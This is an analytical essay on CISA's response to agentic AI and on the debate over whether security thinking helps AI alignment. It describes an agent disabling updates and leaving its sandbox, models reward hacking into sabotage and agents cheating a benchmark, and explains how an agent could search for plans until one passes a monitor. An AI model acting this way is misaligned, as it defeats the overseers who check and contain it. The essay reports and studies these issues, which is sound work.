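CISA's alert of 30 November 2026 looks like the clearest example of a security agency treating AI as business as usual. It concerned ready-made attack systems known as agentic offensive frameworks, such as ARTEX and PentAGI. CISA had responded to numerous incidents involving them at federal agencies, state and local governments, and critical infrastructure organisations, but MeriTalk notes that the agency did not say how many.

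Nearly all of CISA's advice could have been given in 2016. The agency advised organisations to patch, restrict access, divide up networks, put fewer machines on the internet and require logins that are hard to phish. It also advised them to keep logs on a separate, protected system, rehearse their response to an attack, and decide in advance who has the authority to contain one.

Some defenders think familiar measures aren't enough because attacks are now so fast. In Help Net Security's *ARTEX, Cairn and friends* (2026), Florian Roth of the security company Nextron Systems argues that skilled attackers used to be scarce and concentrated on valuable targets. Agents are cheap enough to examine everyone's forgotten websites and old code, so obscurity no longer protects anyone. He also points out that an alert can arrive in seconds, while the decision to take a system offline takes an hour. Besides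 the usual measures, he would remove every service, plugin and permission that an organisation can't justify keeping. The Cloud Security Alliance, an industry group, found that the hardest gaps were organisational, such as approval chains that still require a person to sign off.

Even so, the alert is weak evidence of narrowing. CISA was warning about attackers, so its advice naturally focused on them. CISA may well be right that the tools don't change the underlying techniques. Some of the advice would also help against misalignment. CISA told organisations to watch for disabled security tools and unusual outbound traffic. The first check might have caught the uptime agent if it had included security updates, and the second can reveal an agent leaving its sandbox.

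Taken together, CISA's publications show a focus on adversaries. ExecutiveGov's *NSA, FBI, CISA Warn of China AI Distillation Campaigns* reports that in September 2026 CISA joined the NSA and the FBI in warning that six Chinese companies were training their models on the outputs of American ones. In a review of vulnerabilities summarised in NASCUS's *Recent Cybersecurity Alerts/Updates*, CISA mentioned AI as helping attackers automate their work.

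The agentic AI guidance of May 2026 is an exception. One of its five risk categories includes agents that pursue goals in unintended ways, according to Doolpa's *CISA, NSA and Five Eyes Allies Release First Joint Agentic AI Security Guidance* (2026). Yet when CISA released the guidance, acting director Nick Andersen described the agency's role as supporting AI adoption that is "cyber secure", as quoted in HSToday's *CISA and Partners Release Guide to Secure Adoption of Agentic AI*. The role he described didn't include addressing misalignment, which the guidance covers.

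### Whether CISA could do more

CISA shrank from about 3,400 people to about 2,400 in 2025. It will find it hard to take on a new subject, especially one that few of its remaining staff have studied. Every person it moved to work on misalignment would leave another job undone, and attackers were already using AI against the federal agencies that CISA has to protect.

Money is probably less of an obstacle than finding qualified staff. CISA's budget in 2025 was about $3 billion. A fund the size of the UK's Alignment Project would cost about $20 million, or 0.7% of that budget if CISA paid for it all in one year. But Congress decides what the money is for, and CISA would need staff who could tell a promising alignment proposal from a poor one.

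CISA can be useful without running alignment research. It already works with the NSA and the Departments of Energy and War on a task force, led by NIST's AI centre, that tests AI models for national security risks. It could contribute its knowledge of real networks, for instance by helping to design tests in which an agent has an incentive to switch off updates. The alignment specialists would have to come from elsewhere. NIST's centre is the obvious place to look for them, but it has $10 million and no permanent director, which makes the division of labour less reassuring in the US than in the UK.

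### Whether safety and security are separate subjects

There is a strong practical argument for handling AI risk inside cybersecurity. Almost every large organisation has a security team that can already revoke an agent's access at any hour, while hardly any has an alignment team. If a government created separate rules for misalignment, many organisations would give them to the same security team anyway, which would then have more paperwork. Spring and Bawa made a similar case for testing, and the agencies behind the May guidance want organisations to apply their existing frameworks to agents.

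Other researchers want to keep safety and security separate. Lin, Sun and Shroff (2025), in *AI Safety vs. AI Security*, define safety as preventing unintended harm and security as protecting against deliberate attack. They accept that the two affect each other, since an attack can cause an accident and a system failure can let an attacker in. But they argue that researchers and policymakers need the distinction to know which problem they are working on.

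The distinction between security and safety does help. A lock that stops 99% of burglars and a brake that works 99% of the time need different kinds of testing, because only the lock faces people looking for its weak spot. An agency that had to report on security and safety separately would also find it harder to count an advisory about hackers as progress on misalignment.

Misalignment, however, has features of both safety and security problems. No person intended the harm the uptime agent caused, which makes it a safety problem, but the agent also looked for a way around what people wanted, as a burglar would. If an organisation strictly separated safety from security, the security team could decline the case because there was no attacker, and the safety team could decline it because nothing had malfunctioned.

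Slides by In-Q-Tel (2026), a non-profit that invests in technology for US intelligence agencies, show how a security approach can narrow AI safety. They sort AI incidents into intentional ones, such as data poisoning and stolen models, and unintentional ones, such as user error, discrimination and "unauthorized decisions". An agent that breaks out of its sandbox would presumably count as unintentional, since nobody attacked it, and would be grouped with user error.

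Japan's AI Safety Institute offers a more useful compromise. It starts from standard methods for responding to computer incidents but finds them inadequate for "unobservable decision rationales and uncontrollable abnormal behavior". It therefore adds two criteria for evaluating AI systems: whether people can see what a system is doing, and whether they can contain it. A company can apply both before it knows whether an attacker was involved. Neither provides a way to correct the system's goals, but a security team could start using them without first agreeing on what to call the field.

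A third group sees the software view as a first step towards wider demands. Lai and Spring argued in 2023 that secure software was a foundation for other guardrails. Once a government has established that vendors are responsible for their customers' security, it can more easily ask them to take responsibility for how their models behave, because it already has contacts and reporting channels, and the vendors are used to such requests.

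CISA's record gives this view some support. In 2023 it wrote about attackers, in 2024 about accidents such as the Therac-25 deaths, and in 2026 about agents that pursue the wrong goals. But this order doesn't establish that the earlier work led to the later work. AI agents became much more capable over those years, and several of them broke into other people's computers, which would have got the attention of any security agency. Security work can also use up the money for work on misalignment. A vendor that has just finished an expensive security programme may not welcome a request to investigate its training rewards.

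### Security hygiene and the security mindset

The measures in CISA's November alert are examples of security hygiene, the routine work of patching, backing up and restricting access. Some alignment researchers borrowed a quite different part of computer security, a way of thinking that specialists call the security mindset.

The security specialist Bruce Schneier illustrated the security mindset in 2008 with an ant farm. The toy came without ants, and the buyer filled in a card to have the company post some. Schneier's friend was surprised that anyone could send ants by post. Schneier was more interested that the company would send live ants to any address a customer wrote down.

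Eliezer Yudkowsky, a founder of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, applied the idea to AI alignment. In *Security Mindset and Ordinary Paranoia* (2017), a fictional dialogue, he contrasts the security mindset with the ordinary habit of imagining particular attacks and blocking each one. If a website stores its users' passwords in a file, an ordinarily careful engineer worries that someone might steal the file, and restricts access to it. An engineer with the security mindset notices that the design depends on nobody reading the file, and tries to remove that assumption by storing only a hash of each password. When a user logs in, the website hashes what they type and compares the result with the stored hash. A thief who gets the file then has to guess the passwords, which is very hard if they are strong.

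The second engineer didn't need to imagine how the theft would happen. Yudkowsky wants designers to rely on as few assumptions as possible and to be able to give a short argument that the system is safe if those assumptions hold.

He thinks alignment needs this approach because a capable AI system searches through many options and may find one its designers never considered, as an attacker would, even if it isn't hostile to anyone.

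To practise good security hygiene, the uptime agent's owner would patch the servers and restrict the agent's account. A developer with a security mindset would list their assumptions, such as that uptime reflects a server's health and that an agent that behaves well in tests will behave well afterwards. Both assumptions are false for this agent, and a developer who had written them down might have noticed this before training it. The argument that the security approach narrows AI safety is therefore much stronger against hygiene than against security as a whole. Whether a security agency narrows or widens AI safety could depend on whether it contributes only its checklists or also its best sceptics.

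### Whether machine learning is like computer security

Quintin Pope, an alignment researcher, thinks even the security mindset is the wrong model. In *My Objections to "We're All Gonna Die with Eliezer Yudkowsky"* (2023), he argues that machine learning works so differently from computer security that intuitions from one are a poor guide to the other.

Ordinary software is often fragile, and changing one character in an encryption program can make it worthless. Trained networks can be surprisingly robust to changes in their weights. For example, engineers can often average the weights of two models trained from the same original and get a model that works as well as either. If models are this robust, a small gap in the training may do less damage than a security specialist would expect.

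Pope also stresses that security is hard because intelligent opponents look for flaws. During training there is no such opponent unless the model has already become one. On this view, the developer's job is to avoid creating an adversary, which requires reliability more than defences. Pope adds that a security mindset would be a terrible way to raise children with good values.

The difference between reliability and security is easy to put into numbers. Suppose an automatic check catches 99% of an agent's harmful plans. If the agent makes a harmful plan only occasionally, by mistake, one in 100 gets through, and the company may be able to live with that. If the agent keeps trying different plans until one passes, and the check treats each one independently, its chance of success within 100 attempts is:

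1 − 0.99^100 ≈ 63%

Once an AI has found a plan that gets past the 99% check, it can use that plan every time. The check is therefore poor protection against an AI that searches for such plans, though it is fairly good at catching mistakes.

Defenders of the security mindset can reply that the search for loopholes begins in training, before anything resembling an opponent exists. Training rewards whatever scores well, so a loophole that a model stumbles on once can become a habit. In Anthropic's experiment with loopholes in programming tasks, that habit led to sabotage. Pope could answer that training reinforces only what a model tries, and that developers choose much of what it sees. That was more reassuring in 2023, when models tried fewer things. OpenAI's agents have since found a universal cheat for ExploitGym within four hours.

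But the same Anthropic experiment also supports Pope. Telling the model during training that cheating was acceptable was one of the remedies that worked against the sabotage. A security specialist would not respond to a violation by permitting it. The remedy makes sense only if one considers what a model learns from being rewarded, and hardly anything in computer security prepares people to do that.

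The two sides may partly be giving advice about different stages of development. Pope's objection is most convincing about training, when developers can still influence what kind of system they get. After training, they have a finished model and limited evidence about its dispositions, so it would be rash to assume that the training worked.

Research on AI control starts from that position. In *AI Control*, Greenblatt, Shlegeris and colleagues (2023) looked for ways to use a powerful model safely even if it was deliberately trying to cause harm. In one of their methods, a weaker model that the developer trusts checks the stronger model's code and sends the most suspicious pieces to people. The researchers tested such methods by having a model play the attacker. They argued that a developer who can't rule out a hostile model should want safeguards that would work against one, but they didn't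 claim that real models were hostile. The US agencies adopted a similar assumption in October 2026, when they told operators to expect agents to exploit weaknesses.
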